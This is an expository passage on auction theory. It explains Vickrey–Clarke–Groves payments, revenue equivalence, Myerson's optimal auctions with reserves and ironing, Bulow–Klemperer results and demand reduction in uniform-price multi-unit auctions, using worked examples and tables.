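The first two terms add up to the total value of the outcome, counting agent i's true value and the others' reported values. Agent i can't affect the last term, so agent i wants the planner to choose the outcome with the highest total. The planner will do that if agent i reports truthfully. This holds even if the others lie, because agent i's payoff depends on their reports, not on their true values.

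The choice of hᵢ does not affect anyone's incentives, but it greatly changes how much the planner pays or collects. If hᵢ is always zero, the planner in Example 2 must pay 9 to A, 17 to B and 26 to C, a total of 52, to allocate units worth 26. Clarke's version avoids this by setting hᵢ to the highest total value the others could have had without agent i. Each agent then pays for the loss their presence causes the others. Without A, the other two bidders would have had units worth 9 + 6 + 4 = 19. With A present, they have one worth 9, so A pays 10. Without B, the others would have had 23 instead of 17, so B pays 6. C's presence changes nothing for the others, so C pays nothing. These payments match those in the table, and Clarke's version is the Vickrey rule in a form that applies to any outcome.

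Nisan applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule to a public project, such as a bridge that the government should build only if the citizens' total value exceeds the cost. Suppose the cost is 10 and three citizens value the bridge at 5, 4 and 3. Their total of 12 justifies building it, but removing any one of them would bring the total below 10. Each citizen pays the amount by which the other two's values fall short of the cost, which is 3, 2 and 1 respectively. No citizen can gain by misreporting, but the payments add up to only 6, so the government has to find the other 4 elsewhere.

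Groves payments, suitably adjusted, also make truthful reporting safe when the planner gives some agents more weight than others or adds a bonus to certain outcomes. Nisan states Kevin Roberts's theorem that these are the only strategy-proof rules if there are at least three possible outcomes and agents might attach any values to them. Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this result does not carry over to agents who care only about their own units. With unit demand, there are many other strategy-proof rules.

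### Finding the best allocation

Groves payments require the planner to find the outcome with the highest total value. When the units are identical and each agent's marginal values never rise, the planner can do this by accepting the m highest bids. This never gives an agent a second unit without a first, because the first is worth at least as much to that agent as the second.

If marginal values can rise, sorting may not find the allocation with the highest total value. Suppose there are ten units. One firm needs six for a project worth 13, and two other firms need five each for projects worth 10 each. Fewer units would be worth nothing to any of them. The first firm offers the most per unit, but giving it six leaves only four, which are useless to the others, so the total value is 13. Serving the other two firms instead yields 20.

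Dobzinski and Nisan (2010) point out that this is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Fast methods can come as close to the best total as the planner likes, but they take longer the closer the result has to be. Nisan (2014) notes in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* that the difficulty matters in practice only when the number of units is very large, as in sales of bonds or network capacity, which may involve billions of units.

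A nearly optimal allocation can also give firms a reason to misreport. Suppose the planner in the ten-unit example serves the highest offer per unit first and charges Clarke payments. The first firm wins six units for a project worth 13, and the other two firms get nothing. Without the first firm, the other two would have received a total value of 20, so the first firm must pay 20. It would have done better to understate its value and lose.

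Groves payments give each agent a reason to want the allocation with the highest total value, so if the planner's method fails to find it, an agent may be able to gain by lying in a way that leads the method to a better allocation. One solution is to fix a limited set of allocations in advance, such as those that divide the units into a few large blocks, and always choose the best allocation in that set. Truthful reporting is then safe because no lie can lead to a higher total.

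### Are there any other payments?

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proved that every efficient rule that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy belongs to the class that Groves proposed. The proof requires the domain, the set of valuations that agents might have, to contain every possible valuation of the outcomes, or at least every continuous one. On such a domain, a seller who wants the efficient allocation cannot use payments outside the Groves class to raise more money while keeping agents honest. Bidders for identical units have a much narrower range of possible valuations, because a bidder doesn't care how many units the others get and never values a second unit more than the first. This leaves fewer possible lies to guard against, which might have given the planner more freedom in setting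 the payments.

Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the restriction usually makes no difference. His theorem requires only that the domain be smoothly connected, meaning that any possible valuation can be changed gradually into any other without leaving the domain, with the values changing smoothly and at a limited rate along the way. Every convex domain is smoothly connected. A domain is convex if any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible. Lists of non-increasing marginal values form a convex domain. For example, the list halfway between A's and B's is 9.5, 5.5 and 1.5, which is also non-increasing.

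A's price list in Example 2 shows why the seller can't choose the price of each additional unit freely. Given the bids of B and C, efficiency requires that A get a second unit if it is worth more than 6 to A, and not if it is worth less. If the seller charged only 5 and the unit were worth 5.5 to A, A would claim 6.1 and take a unit that should have gone to C. If the seller charged 6.5 and the unit were worth 6.25, A would claim 5.9 to avoid having to buy it. Only a price of 6 prevents both lies. The same argument fixes the price of the first unit at 4 and of the third at 9. The seller can still choose what A pays for getting no units, which raises or lowers every total on the list by the same amount. That choice is the function hᵢ in the Groves formula.

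Holmström's proof applies a similar idea to decisions of any kind. It starts with Groves payments and adds an extra payment that could vary with the agent's own report. Honest reporting maximizes the total value, so a very small lie reduces the total by much less than the size of the lie. If the extra payment changed steadily with the report, a small lie in the right direction would raise that payment by more than it reduced the total. The extra payment must therefore stay constant along the path from one valuation to another.

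The argument fails if even a small lie hurts the agent. Holmström constructed an example in which an agent's valuation has a kink at the efficient decision. The planner can then add a payment proportional to the agent's report without tempting the agent to exaggerate.

The seller also has some freedom in setting prices when the domain has gaps, as in the case Nisan mentions where values must be whole numbers. Suppose values in Example 1 must be whole numbers and the agent who reported 6 would win any tie at 6. Each winner then had to report at least 7 to win, so the seller can charge each of them 7 instead of 6 and earn 14 without giving anyone a reason to lie. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a generalization of Groves payments to derive the efficient rule that earns the most when the domain has gaps.

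Without such gaps, the only choice left is the price of getting no units. Individual rationality and no subsidy for losers together mean that losers pay nothing. If units were worth nothing to A, it would therefore get none and pay 0. The price of getting no units cannot depend on A's own report, so it must also be 0 for A's actual values. The total prices of one, two and three units are therefore 4, 10 and 19, as under the Vickrey rule. *Efficient and strategy-proof multi-unit object allocation problems with money* (Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa, 2025) shows more generally that if all preferences are quasi-linear and the domain is rich enough, the Vickrey rule is the only rule that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and pays no subsidy to losers. It also shows that these four properties can become incompatible once income effects are possible.

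This result requires both of the last two properties. A seller who charged all five agents in Example 1 an entry fee of 1 would earn 17 instead of 12 and still get honest reports, but the three losers would each lose 1 and would have preferred to stay away. Paying everyone 1 to take part would also keep reports honest, but as Shinozaki and colleagues note, subsidies to losers attract people who only want the money.

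Every rule with all four properties therefore raises exactly 12 for the values in Example 1 and 16 for those in Example 2. A seller who wants more revenue but still needs truthful reports and voluntary participation has to change who gets the units.

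## How much efficiency does a seller give up to raise revenue?

A seller can change who gets the units most simply by setting a reserve price, below which she keeps them. In Example 1, a reserve of 7.50 would raise revenue from 12 to 15, because both winners would still buy. A reserve of 9 would lower revenue to 9, because the agent with value 8 would drop out. Truthful reporting is safe in both cases, because no report affects the reserve.

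A seller who does not know the values cannot tell which of these will happen, so she has to choose the rule that earns the most on average, given her beliefs. Suppose she believes that the values are drawn independently from the same distribution, where F(v) is again the probability of a value below v and f(v) is the density. Suppose also that each agent wants one unit and is risk-neutral, caring only about the average gain.

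### Revenue equivalence

Let Q(v) be the probability that an agent with value v gets a unit, T(v) the agent's average payment, and U(v) = vQ(v) − T(v) the average gain. If this agent reports w instead, the average gain is vQ(w) − T(w), which equals U(w) + (v − w)Q(w). Honesty is an equilibrium only if this is never more than U(v). The same must hold for an agent with value w who considers reporting v. For v above w, the two conditions together give

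Q(w) ≤ [U(v) − U(w)] / (v − w) ≤ Q(v).

A higher value therefore never lowers the chance of winning. As w approaches v, the inequalities also imply that the average gain rises with the value at the rate Q(v). If the lowest possible value is zero, then

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(s) ds.

An agent with value v pays vQ(v) − U(v) on average. Once the seller has decided who wins and what an agent with value zero gains, average revenue is fixed. This result is the revenue equivalence theorem. Vickrey found special cases of it. In 1981, Myerson proved a general version, and John Riley and William Samuelson independently proved another.

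In one example, three bidders compete for two units, and each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two bidders with the highest values win, a bidder with value v loses only when both rivals have higher values, so Q(v) = 1 − (1 − v)². The formula then gives an average payment of v² − ⅔v³. Averaged over all values, this is 1/6, so the three bidders together pay 0.50 on average.

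The seller gets this amount if both winners pay the highest rejected bid. She gets the same amount if winners pay their own bids, because bidders then bid much less than their values. A bidder with value 1 bids 1/3, and one with value 1/2 bids 2/9. The seller also gets the same amount if losers must pay their bids too, as in a lobbying contest. The bidder with value 1/2 then bids only 1/6.

The theorem does not hold when bidders are risk-averse. Klemperer explains that such bidders bid more when winners pay their own bids, because they will accept a smaller gain for a better chance of winning. They still bid their true values in a second-price auction, so the seller earns more when winners pay their own bids. The theorem also does not rank rules that allocate the units differently, as the standard multi-unit auctions often do when bidders want several units.

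### Virtual values

Revenue is the total value of the allocation minus what the agents keep. Giving an extra unit to agents with value v adds v to the total value. But, as in the comparison of lotteries and queues, it also adds (1 − F(v))/f(v) to the agents' gains. The seller gets the remainder, which Myerson's theory calls the virtual value:

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

If an agent with value zero gains nothing, average revenue equals the average sum of the winners' virtual values. To maximize revenue, the seller should therefore give the units to the agents with the highest virtual values, and keep any unit that would otherwise go to an agent with a negative virtual value.

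A distribution is regular if φ(v) rises with v. The agents with the highest values then also have the highest virtual values. To maximize revenue, the seller sets the reserve r at which φ(r) = 0 and sells to the m highest bidders above it. Each winner pays r or the highest rejected bid, whichever is higher. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, φ(v) = 2v − 1 and the reserve is 1/2. The reserve doesn't depend on the number of bidders or units.

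Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, showed that this is the ordinary monopoly problem. A monopolist facing many customers with these values must charge 1 − q to sell to a share q of them, so her revenue per customer is q − q². Selling slightly more adds revenue at the rate 1 − 2q, which is less than the price because she must also lower the price for everyone already buying. The last customer to buy has value v = 1 − q, so this marginal revenue equals 2v − 1, the virtual value φ(v). If production costs nothing, the monopolist charges 1/2 and turns away customers who would pay slightly less. A reserve price withholds units for the same reason. If the seller herself values a unit at c, her best reserve r satisfies φ(r) = c.

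### Two units and three bidders

The three values in the example above average 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 from highest to lowest. Without a reserve, the expected total value is 3/4 + 1/2 = 1.25, and the expected revenue is 2 × 1/4 = 0.50 because both winners pay the lowest value.

With a reserve of 1/2, the result depends on how many bidders have values above it. With probability 3/8 there is exactly one, who pays 1/2. With probability 3/8 there are two, who each pay 1/2. With probability 1/8 all three are above the reserve, and the lowest of them, whose value averages 5/8, sets the price. Otherwise nobody buys. Expected revenue is

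3/8 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 5/4 ≈ 0.719,

and the same calculation for the winners' values gives an expected total value of about 1.047.

| Reserve | Total value | Seller's revenue | Bidders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 1.19 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 1/2 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The optimal reserve raises revenue by 44% and lowers total value by 16%. The bidders lose about 0.42, of which the seller gains 0.22. The other 0.20 is lost because the seller keeps units that somebody wanted.

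Most of this loss comes from the last part of the increase in the reserve. Compared with a reserve of 1/2, a reserve of 1/3 gains about three quarters of the extra revenue and loses about a third as much total value. As the reserve approaches 1/2, the additional sales that the seller gives up would have added almost nothing to her revenue, but each was worth nearly 1/2 to a buyer.

### Selling to the wrong bidder

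If every bidder's value is drawn from the same regular distribution, a seller who maximizes revenue gives up efficiency only by withholding units. Otherwise, she may also want to sell to someone who does not have the highest value.

One such case arises when bidders' values come from different distributions. In Bulow and Roberts's example, the seller has one unit, bidder A's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and bidder B's anywhere between 10 and 30. For the sale to be efficient, B must always win, but in an ordinary rising auction B pays only 5 on average. A minimum bid of 15 raises average revenue to 11.25.

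The optimal rule compares A's virtual value, 2v − 10, with B's, 2v − 30. B wins only if his value exceeds his reserve of 15 and is more than 10 above A's. If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, A wins and pays 7, the lowest report that would still have won. The handicap on B discourages him from pretending to have a low value and raises average revenue to about 12.08.

The other case is when the distribution is not regular. Suppose two bidders compete for one unit, and each is equally likely to value it at 5, 6 or 12. For a finite list of values, the virtual value of v is v minus the gap to the next value times the ratio of the probability of a higher value to the probability of v. This is 5 − 1 × 2 = 3 for a value of 5, 6 − 6 × 1 = 0 for a value of 6, and 12 for a value of 12. The seller would like to favor a bidder with value 5 over one with value 6, but then a bidder with value 6 would report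 5.

Myerson's solution, called ironing, replaces the virtual values in such a stretch with their average and treats all bidders in it alike. Here 5 and 6 both get a virtual value of 1.5. A bidder with value 12 beats either of them, and if neither bidder has value 12, the seller tosses a coin. Average revenue is 7.33, compared with at most 7 if the unit always goes to the bidder with the higher value. The coin toss sometimes gives the unit to a bidder with value 5 when the other has value 6, which lowers the winner's average value by 0.11. But it also reduces what a bidder with value 12 gains by claiming to have value 6, so the seller can charge him more.

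For a continuous distribution, the seller can find these stretches by plotting monopoly revenue against the share of customers served. The distribution is regular if the curve never bends upward. If it does, ironing replaces the dip with a straight line across it.

### One more bidder

Suppose the seller in the two-unit example finds a fourth bidder and sets no reserve. The third-highest of four values averages 2/5, so she earns 2 × 2/5 = 0.80, more than the 0.719 she could earn from three bidders with the best reserve. Total value also rises, to 1.40, because she never withholds a unit.

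Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that if one unit is for sale and the distribution of bidders' values is regular, an auction with one extra bidder and no reserve price earns more on average than any way of selling to the original bidders. With m units, m extra bidders are enough.

The proof uses the fact that when the lowest possible value is zero, an agent's virtual value averages zero, because a seller who always gave him a unit could not charge him anything. Suppose the seller first serves the original bidders as the optimal rule would, then gives any leftover units to the new bidders, whatever their values. She always sells everything, and on average she earns the same as under the optimal rule with the original bidders alone. Among rules that always sell everything, the auction without a reserve earns the most, since it picks the bidders with the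 highest virtual values, so it earns at least as much as that optimal rule.

Bulow and Klemperer concluded that sellers should usually work on attracting bidders instead of calculating the best rule, and they applied this to the sale of companies. In 1993, Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom on terms that discouraged a rival offer from QVC. The boards argued that Paramount had got a better price in return, but the Delaware courts sided with QVC. The theorem supports the courts' decision.

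The extra bidder has to be serious, meaning certain to value the unit at least as much as the seller does. With one unit and one bidder whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller earns 1/4 on average by setting the best reserve. With a second such bidder and no reserve, the seller earns 1/3 on average, so the second bidder must be serious with a probability of at least 3/4 for the seller to earn as much as with the reserve. Reserves are even less attractive if people must pay to take part before they learn their values, because a reserve may then reduce the number of bidders.

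An auction that sells all m units may need m extra bidders to match the maximum revenue a seller could earn from the original bidders. *Strengthening Bulow-Klemperer-Style Results for Multi-Unit Auctions* (Babaioff, Feng and Luo, 2026) describes a regular distribution for which fewer are not enough when there are as many units as bidders, so the number of bidders must double. With 10,000 of each, the seller earns the most by charging 29,999 per unit, even though the expected number of sales at that price is only one-third.

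Fewer extra bidders are needed if very high values are less common. A distribution has a monotone hazard rate if the ratio (1 − F(v))/f(v) never rises with v. The even spread between 0 and 1 has this property. For n units and n bidders, Babaioff, Feng and Luo proved that the number of extra bidders that is enough for every such distribution is at least

(e^(1/e) − 1)n ≈ 0.4447n

and exceeds this by at most 1.05 ln n, rounded up to a whole bidder.

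The number can be derived from the exponential distribution, for which the ratio is constant. If values average 1, the probability of a value above p is e^(−p). The best price is 1, which earns 1/e per original bidder. If the number of bidders then grows by a share x and the seller auctions all n units, the price in a large market settles where n bidders are willing to pay it, so (1 + x)e^(−p) = 1 and p = ln(1 + x). The auction earns as much as the best price did with the original bidders when ln(1 + x) = 1/e, which gives x = e^(1/e) − 1.

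Far fewer extra bidders are needed when units are scarce. In a large market with half as many units as bidders, 4.35% more bidders are enough to reach 99.99% of the optimal revenue for every distribution with a monotone hazard rate. Covering all regular distributions takes 50% more bidders.

### Sellers who do not know the distribution

A seller needs to know F to calculate the optimal reserve. Myerson pointed out that a mistake about F does not give bidders a reason to lie, because their prices still don't depend on their own reports. It only reduces the seller's revenue, and setting the reserve too high is worse than setting it too low. In the two-unit example, the seller earns 0.58 with a reserve of 0.2 but only 0.47 with a reserve of 0.8, which is less than the seller would earn with no reserve.

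Besides recruiting extra bidders, a seller without this knowledge can limit the number of units in advance, based only on the size of the market. Suppose there are as many units as bidders and the seller is satisfied with 80% of the optimal revenue. Babaioff and colleagues found that in a large market she should auction about 80% of the units. She then needs 60% more bidders to guarantee this revenue for any regular distribution, instead of 80% more if she sells everything. With a monotone hazard rate, she needs 15.6% more instead of 34.2%. The cap doesn't help a seller who insists on the full optimal revenue.

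The seller can also estimate demand from the reports themselves, provided no agent's report influences his own price. One way is to divide the agents into two groups at random, find the single price that would earn the most from each group, and offer that price to the other group. Suppose the seller in Example 1 has a unit for everyone, and the values are 10, 6 and 1 in the first group and 8 and 3 in the second. The best price for the first group is 6, which would earn 12, and the best price for the second is 8. Offering 8 to the first group and 6 to the second sells one unit in each and earns 14. A seller who knew all five values could have earned 18 by offering everyone a price of 6.

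Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a competitive auction if, for every list of values, it earns at least a fixed fraction of a benchmark, such as the revenue from the best single price. The guarantee therefore requires no beliefs about the distribution of values. The benchmark must exclude cases where only one agent has a high value, because the other agents' reports then contain no information about what that agent would pay.

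### The frontier between seller and buyers

A seller may care about the buyers' gains as well as revenue, for example because she wants them to come back. The possible compromises form a frontier where neither side can gain on average unless the other loses.

To find it in the two-unit example, suppose the seller counts each unit of the bidders' gain as λ units of revenue. She should then rank bidders by

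(2v − 1) + λ(1 − v).

If λ is 0, the seller sets the reserve at 1/2. If λ is 1/2, this expression is zero at v = 1/3, so she sets the reserve there, which is the compromise reserve in the table. If λ is between 1 and 2, she sets no reserve. Above 2, the expression falls as v rises, and the best rule is a free lottery. The lottery gives the bidders 1.00 and the seller nothing, while the auction without a reserve gives the bidders 0.75 and the seller 0.50. To compromise between these two rules, she chooses one of them at random.

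Babaioff, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms*, determined when reserves alone are enough to trace the whole frontier for a single unit. They are enough if the distribution is regular and (1 − F(v))/f(v) never falls as v rises. The earlier example in which a queue did better than a lottery meets this condition. In that example, the probability of a value above v was 1/(1 + v)², so φ(v) = (v − 1)/2 and the seller's best reserve is 1. With two bidders and one unit, a reserve of 1 gives the seller 0.48 and the bidders 0.92. Without a reserve, the seller gets 0.33 and the bidders get 1.33. Reserves between 0 and 1 give the rest of the frontier.

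With a monotone hazard rate, varying the reserve price traces only the part of the frontier between the seller's optimum and the ordinary second-price auction. To give buyers more than the second-price auction does, the seller must weaken the competition between them. She can do this by allowing fewer different bids, so that more buyers tie and the winner is chosen at random. The extreme case is a free lottery, in which only one bid is possible.

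The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is one way to choose a point on the frontier. It gives each side the same fraction of its best possible outcome. In the two-unit example, a reserve of about 0.09 gives each side 73% of its best outcome and loses almost no total value. For a single unit, the solution preserves at least half of the maximum total value, whatever the distribution.

### What strategy-proofness costs

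Myerson required only that honesty be best on average, but with unit demand and a regular distribution the optimal rule is also strategy-proof, so insisting on strategy-proofness loses no revenue. This remains true when the rule requires ironing. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) cites a 2013 result by Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, which implies that for a single unit, strategy-proof rules can always earn as much as Bayesian ones when values are independent.

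The equivalence can fail when bidders want several units. In an example from the 2013 work, two bidders compete for two units and the seller must allocate both. Each bidder's marginal values are equally likely to be (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3). The best Bayesian rule earns 191/45, or about 4.244, and the best strategy-proof rule earns 38/9, or about 4.222.

The difference here is only half a percent, and Häfner and colleagues show that it disappears if the possible lists of marginal values can be ordered so that neither the marginal values nor the corresponding virtual values fall from one list to the next. The example fails this condition because the virtual value of a second unit falls from 1 for the lowest list to −1 for the middle one, then rises to 3 for the highest.

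Häfner and colleagues were mainly interested in auctions where bidders might see each other's bids before choosing their own, as can happen online. They found that the seller in this example can still earn the full 191/45 by publicly asking the bidders in turn whether they have the highest list and then whether they have the middle one. Answering honestly is best on average at every step, but it is not a dominant strategy. This method does not work in every multi-unit setting.

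When values are correlated, individual rationality limits revenue much more than strategy-proofness does. In another of Myerson's examples, two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100. Both values are low with probability 1/3, both are high with probability 1/3, and they differ with probability 1/3. The seller can run a second-price auction and add a side bet in which each bidder pays 60 if the rival reports 100 and receives 30 if the rival reports 10. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy because a bidder's report does not affect that bidder's own side bet.

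The bet is fair for a bidder with value 10, whose rival probably also has a low value. It costs a bidder with value 100 an average of 30, which is what he expects to gain from the auction, so the seller takes the entire expected value of 70. But bidders would sometimes lose 60 and get nothing. If the seller must never leave an honest bidder worse off than staying out, it could still charge a fixed price of 100 and earn 66.67 on average.

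### Resale and commitment

A seller who deliberately gives a unit to the wrong bidder may gain less from doing so if bidders can resell. In Bulow and Roberts's example, A won with a value of 8 although B's value was 17. If B can buy the unit from A afterwards, B has less reason to bid high in the auction. Lawrence Ausubel and Peter Cramton argued in *The Optimality of Being Efficient* (1999) that perfect resale, in which the bidders complete every worthwhile trade, removes the seller's incentive to misassign units, so she should sell only to the bidders with the highest values.

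Carroll and Segal (2018), in *Robustly Optimal Auctions with Unknown Resale Opportunities*, showed that how much efficiency a seller gives up depends on who benefits from resale. Suppose one bidder has no use for the object, but will learn the others' values after the auction and can resell to the bidder with the highest value for that full amount. The seller should then sell to the reseller at the expected highest value among the other bidders. But if there is even a small chance that resale will be impossible, the reseller refuses that price and the seller earns nothing.

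Carroll and Segal therefore looked for the auction that guarantees the most revenue when the seller does not know how resale will work. In her worst case, all values become public and the losers compete to buy from the winner. The bidder with the highest value can then let somebody else win and buy the object at the second-highest value, so the seller can no longer reduce his profit by assigning it to another bidder. If the seller has to sell, she can do no better than a second-price auction without a reserve price. If she may keep the object, the best rule under suitable regularity conditions adds a separate reserve price for each bidder, and either sells to the bidder with the highest value or does not sell.

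Resale among the bidders thus weakens the case for misassigning units, but not the case for withholding them. In the two-unit example, the winners already have the highest values, so they have nothing to trade with the losers. The reserve of 1/2 depends instead on the seller's commitment not to sell the remaining units later. Ausubel and Cramton identified this commitment as the other assumption behind inefficient optimal auctions. After the auction, the seller holds an average of 0.625 unsold units that are worth nothing to her, and some bidders would pay up to 1/2 for one. If bidders expect her to sell these units later at a lower price, those with values just above 1/2 will wait.

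## What goes wrong when every unit sells at one price?

Under the Vickrey rule, A pays an average of 5 per unit in Example 2 while B pays 6. A seller who dislikes this difference can charge the highest rejected bid for every unit. But as Vickrey warned, this uniform-price rule gives bidders who want several units a reason to misreport.

When all three bidders in Example 2 bid truthfully, the winning bids are 10, 9 and 7, and the highest rejected bid is C's 6. A pays 12 for two units and gains 5. But if A bids for only one unit, C wins the third unit and the highest rejected bid is B's 4. A then gains 6.

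| Bids | Price | Revenue | Total value | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 6 | 18 | 26 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| A bids for one unit, others truthful | 4 | 12 | 25 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| All bid for one unit | 0 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

A pays 4 for one unit or 12 for two, so the second unit adds 8 to A's total payment, although it is worth only 7 to A. Of that 8, 6 is the price of the second unit, which is also what A would pay for it under the Vickrey rule, and 2 is the rise in the price of the first unit. Bidding less for later units to avoid such a rise is called demand reduction.

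When A reduces demand, C gets a unit that he values at 6 and A values at 7, so total value falls by 1. The seller loses more, because revenue falls by a third. The price is now 4, which is B's own bid for a second unit, so B has a reason to withdraw that bid. C then has a reason to withdraw his bid for a second unit too. If all three bid their true values for one unit and nothing for the rest, the price is zero, and nobody can gain by bidding for more. To win a second unit, A would have to outbid C's 6, which would raise the price of both units to 6 and reduce A's gain from 10 to 5.

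### Why the first bid stays truthful

When every unit sells at the highest rejected bid, a bidder's highest bid sets the price only if it loses, and then the bidder wins nothing and pays nothing. Lowering that bid can only lose a unit that was worth buying. But a losing bid for a second unit may set the price the bidder pays for the first, and a losing bid for a third may set the price of the first two. The more units a bidder expects to win, the stronger the reason to bid below value on the next one.

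Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, examined how far this can go. In their simplest case, two bidders compete for two units. Each bidder values both units equally, at an amount v that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Suppose the rival bids his true value for one unit and zero for the other. A bidder who raises her second bid from b to b + ε, where ε is small, wins a second unit with an extra probability of about ε/100, and gains v − b when she does. But if the rival's value is above b, which has probability (100 − b)/100, she wins only one unit and pays ε more for it. The net effect is

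ε(v − b)/100 − ε(100 − b)/100 = −ε(100 − v)/100.

This is negative for every value below 100, so her best second bid is zero. The same reasoning applies to her rival, so these bids form an equilibrium. Each bidder always gets one unit for free. Total value averages 100, compared with 133.33 if the bidder with the higher value got both units. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998), in *Multi-unit auctions with uniform prices*, had already found equilibria with very low prices in a similar model.

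The same auction also has an efficient equilibrium, in which both bidders bid their true values for both units. If one of them drops her second bid, the price does not fall, because the rival's second bid is as high as his first and still sets it. The same rules can therefore earn the seller an average of 66.67 or nothing, depending on which equilibrium the bidders play.

Ausubel and colleagues compared this case with two others in which the bidders' values come from different ranges. Each cell in the table gives average revenue, then average total value. The Vickrey rule gives the same figures as truthful bidding under the uniform-price rule.

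| Rule and bids | Both values 0–100 | One 0–66.67, other 0–133.33 | One 0–80, other 40–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, one true bid each | 0; 100 | not an equilibrium | 0; 100 |
| Uniform price, all bids truthful | 66.67; 133.33 | 55.56; 144.44 | 73.33; 126.67 |
| Pay-as-bid | 66.67; 133.33 | 61.19; 141.68 | about 80; about 125 |

Two of these cells differ from the published ones. Ausubel and colleagues list a zero-revenue equilibrium for the middle case too. But if the stronger bidder has a value of 100, he can safely outbid a rival who never bids more than 66.67 and win both units. He would gain 133 on average, instead of 100 from one free unit.

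For the last case, Ausubel and colleagues report pay-as-bid revenue of 61.99 and total value of 95.22. Total value can't be that low, since giving each bidder one unit would yield 100, and a pay-as-bid auction favors bidders with higher values. Solving for the equilibrium bids gives revenue of about 80 and total value of about 125. Pay-as-bid therefore earns more than truthful uniform pricing in this case. Ausubel and colleagues concluded the opposite because they argued that the efficient allocation also has the highest virtual values, but revenue also depends on how much a bidder with the lowest possible value gains. A stronger bidder with the lowest possible value, 40, gains 20 on average under truthful uniform pricing and 10 under pay-as-bid.

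The efficient equilibrium disappears if the second unit is worth even slightly less than the first. Suppose both bidders' first units are again worth between 0 and 100, and each bidder's second unit is worth half as much as the first. If both bid truthfully and each wins one unit, the price is set by the higher of their two second bids, so the bidder who made it would have paid less by bidding less. Ausubel and colleagues show that the zero-revenue equilibrium is then the only one in which both bidders follow the same strategy and bid more when their values are higher. The seller earns nothing and total value averages 100. Under the Vickrey rule, revenue would average 41.67 and total value 108.33, so demand reduction lowers average revenue by 41.67 but average total value by only 8.33.

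### When can a single price be efficient?

Ausubel and colleagues also proved a general theorem about the uniform-price rule. They assume that the good is perfectly divisible, with a total supply of 1. Each bidder has a constant value per unit up to some capacity, and the other bidders' capacities are always enough to absorb the whole supply. Values may depend on what other bidders know, as long as winning a larger amount is never better news about the good than winning a smaller one. An efficient equilibrium then exists if and only if three conditions hold:

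1. All bidders have the same capacity, λ.
2. 1/λ is a whole number, so the supply divides exactly among bidders who each receive their full capacity.
3. Any two bidders with the same private information expect the same value from a small first amount, given that they win it.

With private values, the third condition holds automatically.

The proof starts from the fact that efficiency requires a bidder with a slightly higher value than a rival to fill her whole capacity before the rival gets anything. Her bid for her last unit must therefore be at least as high as the rival's bid for his first. Since the two values can be arbitrarily close, each bidder must bid the same amount for every unit.

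If the supply is an exact multiple of the number of units each bidder wants, every winner gets all the units he wants and a loser's bid sets the price, so no winner can lower it. Otherwise, one winner gets only some of the units he wants, and his own bid for the rest sets the price. Suppose three bidders each want two units, with values of 10, 8 and 5 per unit, and three units are for sale. If everyone bids truthfully, the bidder with value 8 wins one unit at a price of 8 and gains nothing. If he lowers his bid for a second unit to 5, he still wins one unit but pays 5.

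He must choose this bid before he knows the other values. If they turn out to be 7 and 5, his second bid is too low to win a unit he values at 8, and the unit goes to a bidder who values it at 7. Every equilibrium has some inefficiency of this kind. It arises because bidders lower their bids by different amounts on different units, not simply because they bid low.

The theorem does not apply if each bidder wants only one unit, because a bidder who wins nothing then always sets the price. It also does not apply if the good is worth the same to everybody, because every allocation is then efficient.

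### Which rule does better?

The most common alternative in practice is pay-as-bid. Ausubel and colleagues proved that neither uniform pricing nor pay-as-bid is always better in revenue or in efficiency. In the middle case of the table, uniform pricing with truthful bids produces more total value, while pay-as-bid raises more revenue.

Uniform pricing can also raise more revenue than making winners pay their own bids, even with one unit, where uniform pricing is the second-price auction. Suppose everyone knows that one bidder values the unit at 10, while the other's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. In a second-price auction, the second bidder pays 10 whenever his value is above 10, and average revenue is 9.50. If the winner pays his own bid, neither bidder bids more than 9.75 in equilibrium, and average revenue is about 9.14.

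The ranking is clearer when the bidders are alike. Suppose they all have the same capacity, each values every unit equally up to that capacity, and their per-unit values are drawn from the same regular distribution. Pay-as-bid then has an equilibrium with at least as much revenue and efficiency as any equilibrium of the uniform-price rule, and it is strictly better if the supply is not a multiple of the capacity. In a pay-as-bid auction, lowering the bid for a later unit does not reduce what a bidder pays for earlier ones, so the bidder has no reason to bid less for the later unit when both are worth the same.

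Ausubel and colleagues also studied bidders whose marginal values fall steadily. They assume that there are I identical bidders, who all know that the marginal value at quantity q is v − ρq but do not know how much the seller will offer. Under the uniform-price rule, each bids

v − ρq(I − 1)/(I − 2).

With three bidders, bids therefore fall twice as fast as marginal values, and with ten they fall only 12.5% faster. The bidders are identical, so they share the supply equally and the allocation is efficient. But whenever these linear equilibria exist, average revenue is highest under pay-as-bid, followed by the Vickrey rule and then the uniform-price rule.

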